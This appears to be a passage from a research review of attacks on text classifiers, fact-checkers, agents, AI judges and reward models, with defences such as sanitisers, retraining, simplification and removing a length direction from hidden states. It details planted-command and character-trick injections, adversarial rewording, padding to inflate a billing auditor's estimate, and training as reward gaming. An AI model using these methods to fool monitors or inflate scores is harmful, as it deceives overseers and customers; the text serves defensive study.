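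This test might still miss a provider that rewrites finished answers, because it mainly measures the ratio of the second answer's length to the first's. If a rewriter made every answer 50% longer, answers of 300 and 600 tokens would become 450 and 900, and the second would still be twice as long. The test also relies on the provider to report its token counts truthfully, so it cannot check the hidden part of the bill.

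## A text sanitiser tested on attacks it was not built from

Hoque and colleagues did not run PALACE on cleaned versions of their rewrites. Khan and P (2026) tested sanitisers directly in *Antares-Smaug*, although on a different kind of model and against different attacks. They also designed their main defences without using some types of attack, to see how well a sanitiser handles attacks it was not designed to stop.

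Khan and P attacked Laya, a decision model. Laya takes a text, a question and a list of named options, each with a short description, and returns a probability for every option without generating text. A company might use such a model to sort support tickets, with other software acting on the most probable option before anyone has read the ticket. Laya chooses an option rather than estimating a quantity, so it is not a learned auditor. But the person who writes the ticket may want a particular result, just as a provider wants a high estimate. Laya's weights are public, so Khan and P could also retrain it.

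### Build families and held-out families

The test pool contained 566 items, each a short text with a known right answer, such as a customer comment to label by its sentiment. Khan and P applied 81 automatic edits to every item. Of these, 18 came from four build families, which could be used to build the defences, and 49 came from nine held-out attack families. The other 14 were controls used to identify which part of an attack causes its effect.

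The build families were sentences telling the model which option to choose, bare mentions of the wanted label, noisy or invisible characters, and irrelevant padding. The held-out families included commands in new wording, imitations of the model's own output, false claims that a reviewer had confirmed the label, and other character tricks. Other held-out families disguised the commands, changed the list of options or added many extra sentences.

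Khan and P wrote their main sanitiser from the build families alone. A defence can score well on those families just by recognising the examples it was built from, so held-out families are needed to test whether it works more generally. Before producing any held-out result, they recorded a digital fingerprint of the sanitiser's code, so a later change to its rules would have been detectable. They acknowledge that the separation was still incomplete, because the same people wrote every attack and knew what the held-out families contained.

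They counted success only on items that the model answered correctly before the edit. For most attacks, success meant that the model switched to the attacker's chosen option. For character edits and neutral padding, any wrong answer counted.

### What the frozen sanitiser removed

The frozen sanitiser strips some invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters, collapses repeated words and deletes sentences that match a list of phrases typical of planted commands. The table shows its effect on a version of Laya that Khan and P had fine-tuned on 2,818 synthetic examples. The last column shows the effect of a second sanitiser. Khan and P wrote it before seeing any results, but they knew the full list of attack families, so they call it "informed" and do not count its results as held-out.

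| Attacks | No sanitiser | Frozen sanitiser | Informed sanitiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands and leaked labels (build) | 22.9% | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| Character noise and neutral padding (build) | 17.5% | 12.0% | 15.7% |
| New commands, imitated output and false claims (held out) | 36.8% | 27.0% | 15.5% |
| Character tricks (held out) | 34.9% | 23.7% | 1.5% |
| Disguised commands (held out) | 15.5% | 11.3% | 15.5% |
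| Edited descriptions and decoy options (held out) | 6.1% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Floods of extra text (held out) | 21.6% | 21.4% | 26.6% |

The frozen sanitiser cut the success of build-family commands and leaked labels by 72%, but it cut the success of held-out sentences by only 27% and made almost no difference to floods. Accuracy on unedited texts stayed at 87.1%, so someone who tested only on the build families could have concluded that the sanitiser solved most of the problem without reducing accuracy. Accuracy held up because the rules don't change ordinary prose, but many of the held-out sentences are also ordinary prose, so the rules miss them.

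The informed sanitiser did much better on held-out sentences, so part of the first sanitiser's weakness came from restrictions on what could be used to build it. The informed sanitiser almost eliminated the held-out character tricks, because cleaning can often restore the original text. The Unicode standard catalogues every character, so a defender can write rules for whole classes of invisible or equivalent ones. Nobody can list every misleading sentence this way, and the informed sanitiser had no effect on disguised commands.

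The controls show that merely naming the attacker's option was often enough to mislead the public version of Laya. A sentence that mentioned the option harmlessly succeeded 40.4% of the time, and one that explicitly ruled it out still succeeded 31.9% of the time. A command that named no option succeeded only 5.2% of the time. The fine-tuned version was misled less often, 13.8% of the time by the harmless mention and 3.4% by the denial.

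An option's name therefore influences the decision much more than its description, where adding instructions succeeded about 2% of the time. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram had already found that open decision models, including Laya, follow the names of options more than their written definitions (*Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, 2026). In honest text, a word that matches an option's name is probably a useful clue, much as answer length is for PALACE.

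Khan and P also tried renaming the options with single letters, so that a planted name would not match any of them. Held-out sentences then succeeded 26.0% of the time, about as often as with the frozen sanitiser, although they had not designed the renaming around any particular attack. But the success rate of edited descriptions and decoy options rose from 6.1% to 15.5%, perhaps because the model had to rely more on descriptions once the names were meaningless.

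### Retraining on attacked examples

A defender can also change the model instead of the text. Khan and P fine-tuned Laya on the same 2,818 examples plus 761 more with attacks from the build families added. A control model received the same extra examples without the attacks, so extra training alone could not explain a difference between the two.

Retraining worked far better against sentence attacks than the frozen sanitiser did. Held-out sentence attacks succeeded 33.4% of the time against the control and 3.4% against the retrained model. Training on only one family of commands also cut the success rate by 30 points, and training on only leaked labels cut it by 29. Khan and P conclude that the protection covers the general form of the attack, a sentence in the text that names an option, and does not depend on the exact wording.

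Retraining did much less against character edits. The headline fall in success rate, from 25% to 20%, combines held-out character edits with held-out neutral padding. Measured separately, the success rate of character edits fell by only 3.0 points from about 35%, while that of padding fell by 7.4 points from about 17%.

The damage from a character edit closely tracked the number of extra tokens it created. With the worst edit, the fine-tuned model lost 72% of its right answers. Such edits probably break familiar words into fragments the model can't interpret, and a few hundred attacked examples may be too few to train it to handle such text.

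Sanitising and retraining complement each other. With the informed sanitiser in front of the retrained model, held-out sentences succeeded 2.4% of the time, and padding and character edits from all families together succeeded 9.1% of the time. Each retrained model came from a single training run. Two runs of the original fine-tuning differed by 1.1 points on average across attack families, so variation between runs could explain small differences between defences, but not the 30-point improvement.

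A held-out test is harder when the new attacks are less like the old ones. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) covers four systems that detect intrusions in network traffic. All four caught slightly altered versions of known attacks more often than attacks from families missing from their training, by 23.5 to 71.8 percentage points. By contrast, *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. The detector still caught 99.98% of attacks on average when its developers left out each of four attack families in turn. These families share a goal, so they may have more in common than different kinds of network attack do.

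A good held-out score therefore means little without a description of which attacks the testers held out. For Laya, commands in new wording turned out to closely resemble the training attacks, but character tricks did not.

### Checking an answer by deleting option names

Another approach is to withhold suspicious answers and leave both the text and the model unchanged. The model's own confidence is a poor guide to which answers to withhold, because when commands in new wording succeeded against the fine-tuned model, it gave the attacker's option a median probability of 0.97.

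Khan and P instead deleted every option name from the text, ran the model again and measured how far the probabilities moved. They should move a lot if the answer depended on a planted name, but barely change if it depended on the rest of the text. The check doesn't require examples of attacks or knowledge of the right answer.

The deletion produced a larger shift for a successful held-out sentence attack than for an unattacked item 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For held-out character edits and neutral padding, the figure was 46%, no better than chance, because those edits don't add a name for the check to delete.

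A defender using the check must decide how large a shift counts as suspicious. Khan and P set the threshold so that 5% of honest texts from familiar tasks would exceed it. When they tested 220 items that had either a list of options new to the model or text in other languages, 8% of the honest texts exceeded it. For three other checks, based on confidence, the order of the options and the removal of single sentences, the share of honest texts flagged rose from 5% to between 14% and 18%.

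The threshold reflects only how honest texts behaved in the original data. On a new task, honest texts may contain more words that happen to be option names, so deleting those words removes real evidence. The model may also start out less certain, so any change to the text moves its answer further. Its accuracy was 93.6% on the familiar tasks, 82.0% with the new options and 72.5% in other languages, which fits the second explanation. Khan and P did not establish the cause, but they conclude that a threshold must be reset for each new use. With 220 items, the rise from 5% to 8% is about seven texts, so some of it could be chance.

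Small changes in the false-alarm rate matter when attacks are rare. The deletion check caught 67% of successful held-out attacks on the new data. If one text in 100 contained such an attack, about one flagged text in 13 would be a real attack at a false-alarm rate of 8%, compared with one in eight at the intended 5%.

### Why average success misleads

The results so far are averages over fixed attack strings, which are the particular pieces of text an attacker adds. An adaptive attacker can try several strings on the same item and use whichever works. To measure both, let s(i, j) be 1 if string j succeeds on item i and 0 if it fails. Then

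average success = the mean of s(i, j) over all items and all strings

best-of-many success = the mean over all items of the largest s(i, j) for that item

Average success and best-of-many success can differ greatly. Suppose ten strings each succeed on a different tenth of the items. Average success is 10%, but an attacker who picks the right string for each item succeeds on all of them. If all ten strings succeeded on the same tenth, best-of-many success would also be 10%.

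Khan and P calculated the second measure for 34 held-out strings. The table shows the share of items on which at least one string succeeded, as the number of strings available to the attacker grows.

| Model and defence | 1 string | 5 strings | 10 strings | All 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Laya | 23.2% | 53.9% | 65.3% | 87.0% |
| With the frozen sanitiser | 18.1% | 48.6% | 60.1% | 84.2% |
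| With the informed sanitiser | 13.3% | 31.0% | 38.6% | 54.0% |
| Retrained on all build families | 5.3% | 15.0% | 26.2% | 57.9% |
| Retrained, with the informed sanitiser | 2.8% | 9.5% | 14.7% | 34.6% |

The frozen sanitiser lowers the attacker's success by about a fifth with one string but by only 3% with all 34, because when one string fails on an item, another usually works. The retrained model looks nearly safe on average, but at least one string works against it on 58% of items.

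The sanitiser's weaknesses overlap somewhat. If each of the 34 strings had an independent 5.3% chance of succeeding on every item, at least one would succeed on 84% of items. The actual figure is 58%, so nearly all the strings fail on some items, while a few work on each of the others.

The calculation picks the best string with hindsight, whereas a real attacker would need to see the model's probabilities or test the strings on a similar model. Testing on a similar model looks practical for Laya, since its weights are public and the strings that worked best on the public version also tended to work best on the fine-tuned one. For an attacker limited to these 34 strings, 58% is the maximum. An attacker who searched automatically for new strings might do better, but Khan and P did not try this. Similarly, an average over fixed rewrites would understate the slack in a billing audit.

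Picking the best of many attempts can also exaggerate an attack's success, because some edits change the right answer and a search for successful edits tends to select them. In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model with the same kind of interface as Laya. For 69.7% of samples, at least one edit made Jev answer wrongly. That fell to 36.6% when they counted only edits after which two other language models could still find the original answer.

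Khan and P report no comparable check. Invisible characters clearly do not change the right answer, but a person might reasonably give some weight to a statement that a reviewer had already confirmed a label.

### Added text compared with a longer answer

The 81 edits insert sentences, alter characters or change the options. None paraphrases the text, and most leave the original wording in place. The long rewrites that raised PALACE's estimates changed the wording throughout, so there is no inserted sentence for a filter to remove or planted name for a deletion check to find.

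Other studies of decision models suggest that paraphrasing matters mainly when it pushes in a particular direction. Lan and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each text four times without any feedback from Jev. In each of 16 groups of tasks, no more than 7% of samples had a valid paraphrase that made Jev answer wrongly. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, used decision models to pick the better of two answers. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, although the rewrites may also have made the answer less clear. Small effects also don't show in a decision model's answer, which changes only when another option overtakes the first. PALACE returns a number, so even a modest push towards a higher estimate can affect a bill.

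Stability under rewording can also be misleading. In *Type-Safe Decision Frameworks for Agentic 5G Control* (2026), a study of models that help manage mobile networks, four rewordings of the questions changed a fine-tuned Laya's accuracy by at most 0.4 points. The study calls this insensitivity rather than robustness, since a model that ignored the wording would pass the same test. A billing auditor that always returned the same number would have no slack and would be useless. A test with reworded answers therefore needs a companion test that changes the true count and checks whether the estimate follows.

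The success rates measured on Laya may not carry over to other models or to real text. Every model in the study is a version of Laya, and a language model wrote all 566 items and their labels, although a second model agreed with 94% to 99% of the labels in the files the items came from. Wu and Lim (2026) found in *Decision Hijacking* that planted text made Jev choose the attacker's option in 1.8% of cases, or 3.5% when the attacker could use Jev's scores to improve the text. Lan and colleagues, using other tasks, found that at least one of four added instructions changed Jev's answer on 46.3% of samples. This gap suggests that the task matters as much as the model. Khan and P expect the ranking of attacks and the contrast between defences to hold up better than the exact percentages.

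Neutral padding is the closest parallel to a longer answer, because it adds length without giving an instruction or naming an option. Adding 100 words of irrelevant office notices eliminated about 17% of the right answers, although the original text was still there in full. Khan and P had predicted that padding placed after the text would lower accuracy by under two points unless it pushed the text beyond what Laya can read.

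Khan and T (2026) tested padding in more detail in a companion study, *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* They placed short texts among different kinds of filler, keeping each input short enough for Laya to read in full. With 100 tokens of office notices, the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 95% to 62%. A version also trained on padded copies fell only to 77%.

The benefit of that training depended on the filler. Averaged over all lengths and positions, the training raised accuracy by 19.2 points with office notices, the kind of padding it used, and by 13.2 points with encyclopedia sentences, which the model had not seen as padding. With filler that resembled the texts Laya normally judges, accuracy fell by 2.0 points, which could be chance. The model had apparently learned to ignore text that was clearly about something else. The extra words in a long rewrite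 are about the same subject as the answer, so retraining an auditor on padded answers might not protect it against rewritten ones.

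## Fact-checking systems and simplifying text before it is checked

Meaning-level normalisation means rewriting every input into one plain style before it reaches the predictor. Unlike a string sanitiser, which leaves well-formed prose unchanged, a language model that simplifies every text would at least change a padded answer. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) reworded claims to mislead automated fact-checkers, then tried this defence.

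A fact-checking system takes a short claim, searches for evidence, compares the two and returns a verdict. Like Laya, it is not a learned auditor, but the party it checks writes the claim. That party has less control than a provider in a billing audit, because the system also reads evidence from other sources.

Researchers already rewrite text before checking it, usually to make the check more accurate. *Understanding before verifying* (2026), a study of citation checking, lists earlier systems that turn a messy social media post into one clear claim, or split a passage into statements that can be checked one at a time. These systems handle unclear text, which is easier than handling text deliberately worded to cause a mistake.

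### Five hundred claims and ten attempts

Bethany and colleagues used political statements that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, had already rated. They left out claims too vague to check, drew 500 at random and reduced PolitiFact's six ratings to true or false. About 85% of the claims in the full dataset are false.

Three of the four systems combine a language model with live web search. Verifact and ICL are research systems that Bethany and colleagues rebuilt with two 2024 models, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2-VL. Perplexity is a commercial search service. The fourth, ClaimBuster, is older and finds evidence by matching words.

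The attacker, a language model, could submit at most ten rewrites of each claim and learned only whether the system judged each one true or false. Commercial services charge for queries and limit their number, so a real attacker would face similar restrictions. A rewrite succeeded if it produced a wrong verdict and passed several tests of meaning. Bethany and Chiang (2025) explain in *CAMOUFLAGE*, an earlier version of the study, that they counted only claims the system had judged correctly before the rewording, which for Verifact was 412 of the 500.

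### Testing whether a rewrite keeps the meaning

Every rewrite had to reach a minimum on two similarity scores. For the first, a model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score depends on the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors, and is 1 when they point the same way. It had to be at least 0.61. The second, BERTScore, matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other and averages the matches in both directions. It had to be at least 0.77. GPT-4o then judged whether the core assertion was unchanged, and a smaller model checked that the text was readable.

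Each test can miss changes in meaning. A score for the whole sentence may hardly move when one detail changes. *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a false claim that a film came out in 2010. One rewrite corrected the year to 2007, so it no longer made the false claim, but a conventional count would still treat it as a successful attack. BERTScore can also stay high when a rewrite keeps most of the original words but adds a qualifier that weakens the claim. The GPT-4o check should catch some of these cases, but GPT-4o also wrote the rewrites, so it may miss its own mistakes.

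Hedging is the hardest case. Bethany and Chiang give the example of a false claim that a law backed by Virginia Democrats had barred sheriffs from having military equipment. The rewrite described a proposal that had reportedly suggested a restriction. The fact-checker called the rewrite true, and the study counted this as a success. But the weaker claim about a proposal could be true even though the original claim about a law was false. If so, the fact-checker was right about the text it received.

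To set the minimum scores, three annotators compared 200 pairs of original and rewritten claims. Their agreement on meaning was 0.61 on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the annotators would have agreed half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.61 means they agreed about 80% of the time. On readability they agreed every time. Bethany and colleagues chose minimums strict enough that, of the 200 pairs, none that the annotators judged unacceptable passed all the tests, although many acceptable rewrites failed.

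The annotators did not judge the rewrites that succeeded, a limitation Bethany and colleagues list. This matters because a search for successful rewrites tends to select ones that change the meaning, as with the edits tested on Jev.

Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DECEIVE-AFC*, measured this tendency in a similar attack. When they checked meaning during the search, 42.1% of claims got a wrong verdict and 36.6% also passed the final tests. Without that check, the figures were 43.3% and 23.1%. The share of apparent successes that were invalid was almost half without the check, compared with about an eighth with it.

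Cen and colleagues used a stricter test. They split a claim into its subject, relation, object and important details, such as dates and quantities, and required every part to be recoverable from the rewrite. One attack that drops details had a success rate of 41.07%. Requiring a high similarity score lowered it only to 40.27%, but their test lowered it to 2.13%.

That attack is an extreme case because it removes information by design. Against another fact-checker, the figure for a different style of rewriting fell only from 57.1% to 51.7% under the same test. The results of Bethany and colleagues probably include some changed claims, but we can't reliably estimate how many from these figures.

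The stricter test also seems easier for people to apply. Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.84 when they judged whether the original claim survived, and the automatic version agreed with their final labels on 87.5% of 400 pairs. But the test only checks that the original claim is still there, so a rewrite can add new material and pass. An answer padded with extra working would pass, so a test for billing audits would also have to check that the rewrite adds nothing.

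### How often rewording changed the verdict

The table gives the success rates against each system. The word-level column shows the best of four older attacks that change individual words or characters. In the full attack, a second model revises the rewriter's instructions after each failure. The rewriter-only column shows the results with fixed instructions.

| System | Accuracy on original claims | Word-level edits | Rewriter only | Full attack |
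|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.2% | 1.2% | 14.6% | 20.0% |
| ICL | 71.2% | 3.9% | 20.1% | 30.4% |
| Verifact | 82.4% | 2.2% | 35.9% | 40.3% |
| ClaimBuster | 61.0% | 26.6% | 95.0% | 97.0% |

Against the three modern systems, the full attack succeeded 20% to 40% of the time, while word-level edits succeeded at most 3.9% of the time. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. The older attacks depend on measuring how each small edit changes the probability of a verdict, which the real systems don't reveal. They therefore had to be developed on a substitute model with different weaknesses, while the rewriter worked directly on its target.

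The rewriter-only results help to separate these advantages. Because its instructions are fixed, the rewriter learns nothing from failed attempts and uses the verdicts only to decide when to stop. It still succeeded 15% to 36% of the time on the modern systems, so most of the difference seems to come from rewording whole sentences. However, some of its success may come from having several attempts against the real target.

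Ou and colleagues make a fairer comparison because they developed their rewrites on a substitute system before testing them on three others. The rewrites succeeded 18.8% to 31.4% of the time, compared with at most 12.1% for character-level edits. On one system, accuracy fell from 78.7% to 53.7%. The final scoring used a looser test of meaning, which required only that the two claims did not contradict each other. People checked the borderline cases. Some hedged claims may therefore have counted as successes.

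ClaimBuster's 97% should be read differently, because the system often replied that it had too little information about a reworded claim, and Bethany and colleagues counted that reply as wrong. In those cases the rewording stopped ClaimBuster from finding evidence but did not lead it to accept a false claim. This failure is less serious than a confident wrong verdict, because a person could follow up an inconclusive reply.

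The accuracy figures are also less impressive than they look, because a system that called every claim false would have been right about 85% of the time, almost as often as Perplexity. Some correct verdicts may therefore reflect a tendency to answer "false", and the success rates are weak evidence of how well these systems resist attacks on true claims.

Successful rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the originals and harder to read. Their average reading-ease score, which falls as words and sentences get longer, was 40 to 43, compared with 64 for the originals. They also used more hedging words such as "might" and "reportedly". Bethany and colleagues suggest that the extra words make the central claim harder to find and that the hedging makes that claim harder to match with evidence.

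This comparison cannot show that length or difficulty caused the wrong verdicts. It compares successful rewrites with the original claims but not with the failed rewrites, which may have been just as long. GPT-4o may write longer sentences than politicians do. Bethany and colleagues describe the patterns as correlations and recommend testing each kind of change separately.

### Simplifying every claim first

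In this defence, GPT-4o simplifies the text before it reaches the fact-checker. It is instructed to keep the exact meaning, remove needless complexity and ambiguous qualifiers, and use plain, direct language. Bethany and colleagues applied the defence to the rewrites that had already misled the fact-checker.

| System | Success before | Success after | Successful rewrites that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
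| Perplexity | 20.0% | 10.4% | 52% |
| ICL | 30.4% | 10.6% | 35% |
| Verifact | 40.3% | 20.8% | 51% |
| ClaimBuster | 97.0% | 58.3% | 60% |

Simplifying the claims roughly halved the rewrites' success rate on two of the modern systems and cut it by about two thirds on the third. The simplified claims were easier to read than the rewrites but harder than the originals, with average readability scores between 53 and 56. ClaimBuster improved least in relative terms, probably because it still relied on the simplified claim sharing words with its stored evidence.

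Part of the improvement may be due to chance. Every rewrite in this test had fooled its fact-checking system once, in some cases after several other rewrites had failed. Web searches and language models do not always return the same result, so some of them might have failed on a second try even without simplification. Bethany and colleagues do not report resubmitting the rewrites unchanged, which would have measured this effect.

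The attacker also could not adapt to the simplifier, which was added after it had finished its rewrites. Adapting would be easy in principle. If the simplifier were part of the system, the attacker could submit rewrites as before and learn from each verdict whether a rewrite had survived simplification. Bethany and colleagues do not report such a test. The rates in the table are better read as a minimum for an adaptive attacker who can also practise on an undefended copy, because that attacker could match them by reusing the old rewrites.

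They also do not report how simplification affects honest claims, which could decide whether the defence is worthwhile. On Verifact, simplification prevented about 20 wrong verdicts for every 100 attacked claims. If one claim in 20 were an attack, it would prevent about one wrong verdict per 100 claims submitted. New mistakes on just over 1% of the honest claims would cancel that benefit.

Research on a related task, matching claims with existing fact-checks, gives some reason for optimism. In *When Claims Evolve*, Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) edited claims the way social media users do, with typos, other dialects or different names, then used GPT-4o to rewrite each claim in a standard form. They scored matching systems from 0 to 1 by how high the right fact-check appeared in the top 20 results. For a small, widely used model, typos lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.68. Rewriting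 raised the score to 0.78 on claims with typos and 0.77 on unedited ones.

The rewriting step repaired the damage, generally with no apparent drop in performance on unedited claims, though in one comparison a fine-tuned version of the same model fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on them. Matching also tolerates some rewriting errors. Magomere and colleagues treat a claim and its negation as belonging to the same fact-check, so a rewriting step that accidentally dropped "not" might lose no points. The same error would cause a system that must decide whether the claim is true to give the wrong verdict.

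The instruction to remove ambiguous qualifiers is especially risky because the simplifier cannot determine who added a qualifier or why. Removing "reportedly" restores the original claim if an attacker added the word to disguise a falsehood, but it overstates the writer's claim if an honest writer used the word because the evidence was uncertain.

Language models tend to make this kind of mistake even without such an instruction. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), models repeatedly paraphrased and simplified hospital reports on chest X-rays. Once a model had made a statement more certain than the source, later rewrites rarely reversed the change, while shifts towards less certainty were less stable. A defence that rewrites every claim would therefore tend to make careful claims overconfident.

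### Keeping facts while removing influence

In *PARSE*, Pai (2026) tested rewriting on longer documents, where losing facts is a bigger problem. In the tests, an AI agent reads a document to complete a task for its user. An attacker has planted text in the document to try to redirect the agent, written to match the professional language around it. The 122 test documents were real and included company filings, federal regulations and medical abstracts. A language model wrote the tasks and the planted text, and no person checked them.

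Plain paraphrasing barely reduced the attack's success rate, from 25.4% of documents to 24.6%, a difference of one document. The share of tasks that the agent completed fell from 91.8% to 82.8%. One company's filing, for example, stated that sales in one segment had risen by $116.9 million to $380.1 million, and gave the amounts due to organic growth and to acquisitions. The paraphrase mentioned substantial growth from both sources but omitted every figure.

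In an earlier study by Pai that used artificial documents, paraphrasing cut the success of similar attacks by 55% to 84%. A defence that looks effective on artificial text can therefore do almost nothing on real text.

PARSE, Pai's proposed system, tries to keep a document's facts while removing its influence on the reader. For documents that seem likely to direct the reader, it scores each sentence for signs of planted text and extracts a list of facts. It then rewrites the suspicious sentences and checks that every fact is still there. If one is missing, it rewrites them once more. It only paraphrases the remaining documents, which make up 59% of the test set.

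With PARSE, the attack succeeded on 15.6% of documents and the agent completed 86.9% of its tasks. Compared with no defence, that is 12 fewer successful attacks and six fewer completed tasks. The reduction in successful attacks was not statistically significant after Pai corrected for having tested seven defences. Marking the retrieved text so that the agent could tell it from its instructions added almost no overhead, and with it the attack succeeded on 18.9% of documents and the agent completed 92.6% of its tasks. The attack succeeded on only four fewer documents with PARSE than with marking.

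Pai states that the tests did not include attackers who knew how PARSE works, and describes two ways such an attacker might adapt. The attacker could write planted text that seems harmless enough for its document to receive only the plain paraphrase. The attacker could also make the planted text look like a fact, so that PARSE would add it to the list and preserve it during the rewriting.

The second weakness comes from the same feature that protects the figures. A rewriting step has to decide what content to keep, and an attacker can disguise text meant to influence the checker as content worth keeping. A stricter step would remove more of this text but also more of the facts the user needs.

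### Shortening answers before a billing audit

The effect of shortening on PALACE can only be inferred. Suppose the auditor uses a language model N to rewrite each answer as briefly as possible and then computes f(P, N(A)). N would probably remove repetition, wordy phrases and restatements of the question. PALACE would also receive the token count of the shortened answer, so padding would no longer inflate that number directly. In the train example, the plain answer and the fuller one could both become "90 km/h", and the 120-token difference between them would disappear.

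The auditor would need retraining on shortened answers with their true reasoning token counts. Otherwise, if it had learned that hidden reasoning is about ten times as long as the answer, shortening an honest answer from 300 tokens to 200 would lower its estimate from 3,000 to 2,000, and an honest report of 3,000 would look 50% too high.

Even after retraining, the auditor would probably be less accurate on honest answers, since their original length is a useful clue. Part of that clue would remain, because answers with more content would still be longer after shortening. The remaining length would also be harder to fake, since the provider would have to add content rather than use wordier phrasing. Extra content takes more effort to produce and may introduce errors that customers notice.

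It is hard to decide whether the shortener should keep explanations. If it keeps every fact, as PARSE tries to, the provider can still raise the estimate by adding correct but unnecessary working. If it keeps only the result, the auditor also loses the working in honest answers. Accuracy would probably suffer most in mathematics, where PALACE seems to rely more on content. If every mathematics answer became a single number, the auditor would have little information beyond the prompt.

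An adaptive provider could run the same shortener, or a similar one, on several versions of an answer and send the one whose shortened form receives the highest estimate. A language model does not shorten every wording to exactly the same text, so the provider could probably still raise the estimate somewhat by changing the wording. To measure how much, a tester would have to train the rewriter against the shortener and then compare the estimates. The tester would also have to run the retrained auditor on ordinary answers to measure how much accuracy it had lost.

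At Gemini 3 Flash's early-2026 prices, shortening a 450-token answer to 300 tokens would cost only about 0.11 cents, and a customer could audit just a sample of answers. If shortening removed half of the 30% increase that long rewrites caused, a provider whose model generated 950 hidden tokens could still report about 1,094 and match the estimate exactly. At $50 per million tokens, that would add 0.72 cents to each answer, much more than the cost of shortening it. The check on totals would also miss this overcharge if the provider rewrote every answer.

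## Verbose rewrites scored by AI judges and reward models

A defender could correct how the auditor responds to length instead of shortening every answer. Most research on such corrections concerns AI judges and reward models, which, like the auditor, read an answer and return a verdict or a score.

An AI judge is a language model that grades an answer or picks the better of two. Developers use judges to rank models because paying people to read thousands of answers is slow and expensive. A reward model gives an answer a single score. Developers usually train one on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one, then use its scores to train a language model to write answers that score highly.

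A company benefits when an AI judge ranks its model first. A language model being trained with a reward model has no commercial interest, but training makes whatever raises its score more common, so the effect is much the same. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) therefore treats the model in training as an adaptive attacker on the reward model.

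### Why length is hard to discount

People who compare two answers tend to pick the longer one, sometimes rightly, because it may cover a case that the shorter one missed. Reward models trained on these choices learn to favour length whether or not the extra text is useful.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence on how much of the preference for longer answers is justified. Reward scores rise with length when the extra words carry information, but the increase levels off beyond about 100 tokens. Two earlier methods weakened the link between length and reward but also made reward models less accurate overall. Their failure rate more than doubled on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

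An ideal scorer would give credit for useful additions and ignore padding. A correction that uses only the word count can't do this, because it makes the same adjustment for a useful paragraph as for an empty one of the same length.

### Judges and reward models given padded answers

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges 50 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and an unbiased judge was supposed to call every pair a tie. The bias score is

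bias = share of pairs where the judge prefers the longer answer − share where it prefers the shorter one

Three judges favoured the expanded answers: Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter answers at −0.12. With 50 pairs, Llama's score means it chose the longer answer 22 more times than the shorter one. Claude chose the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one, which could easily be chance unless it called most pairs a tie.

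Soumik also tested 25 pairs in which one answer had been cut off. All five judges picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time. This suggests that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o do not simply prefer short text. The result is less informative about the other three, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would get every pair right.

Formatting had a larger effect than length. Four of the judges strongly preferred answers with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, to plain prose with the same content. Claude Sonnet 4 scored +0.68 on this test. An author who found that padding did not raise that judge's scores could add bullet points instead.

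Reward models also differ in how they treat length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on school mathematics problems, where an answer can grow longer without becoming more or less correct. For each problem, they collected a wrong solution, averaging 184 words, and a correct one, averaging 171. They had a language model expand the correct solution to an average of 477 words. A reward model passed if it scored the correct solution above the wrong one, and a model with no length bias should pass equally often with the concise and expanded versions.

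The oldest model, a 2023 reward model built on DeBERTa, did no better than chance at choosing the correct solution when the solutions were concise. It chose correctly much more often when they were expanded, although the mathematics had not changed. Several newer models became more likely to prefer the wrong solution when the correct one was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

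These models sometimes penalised length so heavily that a wrong answer outscored a correct but longer one. Some penalty is defensible, since a reader might reasonably mark down a 477-word solution to a school problem.

### Removing the internal direction that tracks length

Fein and colleagues corrected the reward models without retraining them. A reward model converts an answer into a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. It then multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds the results to get the score. The correction changes the hidden state just before this last step.

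The researchers first recorded the hidden states for many expanded solutions and for the concise solutions to the same problems. They averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that separates long answers from short ones. For any new answer with hidden state h, they then removed the part that lies along p:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

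The reward model computes its score from h′ as usual. The researchers then repeated the original test to see whether the gap between concise and expanded solutions had closed.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers and the second tracks length. A concise answer is (3, 1) and its padded version is (3, 5). If the weights are 2 and 0.5, the concise answer scores 6.5 and the padded one 8.5. Removing the second number gives both a score of 6. If the second weight were −0.5, the scores would be 5.5 and 3.5, and removing the second number would still give both a score of 6.

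The method therefore works whether a model rewards length or penalises it. A fixed per-word penalty would reduce the bias with the first set of weights but make it worse with the second.

In the mathematics test, the correction narrowed the gaps in both directions without reducing accuracy on concise solutions. On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues count this as no meaningful loss, but they would have accepted a fall of up to five points.

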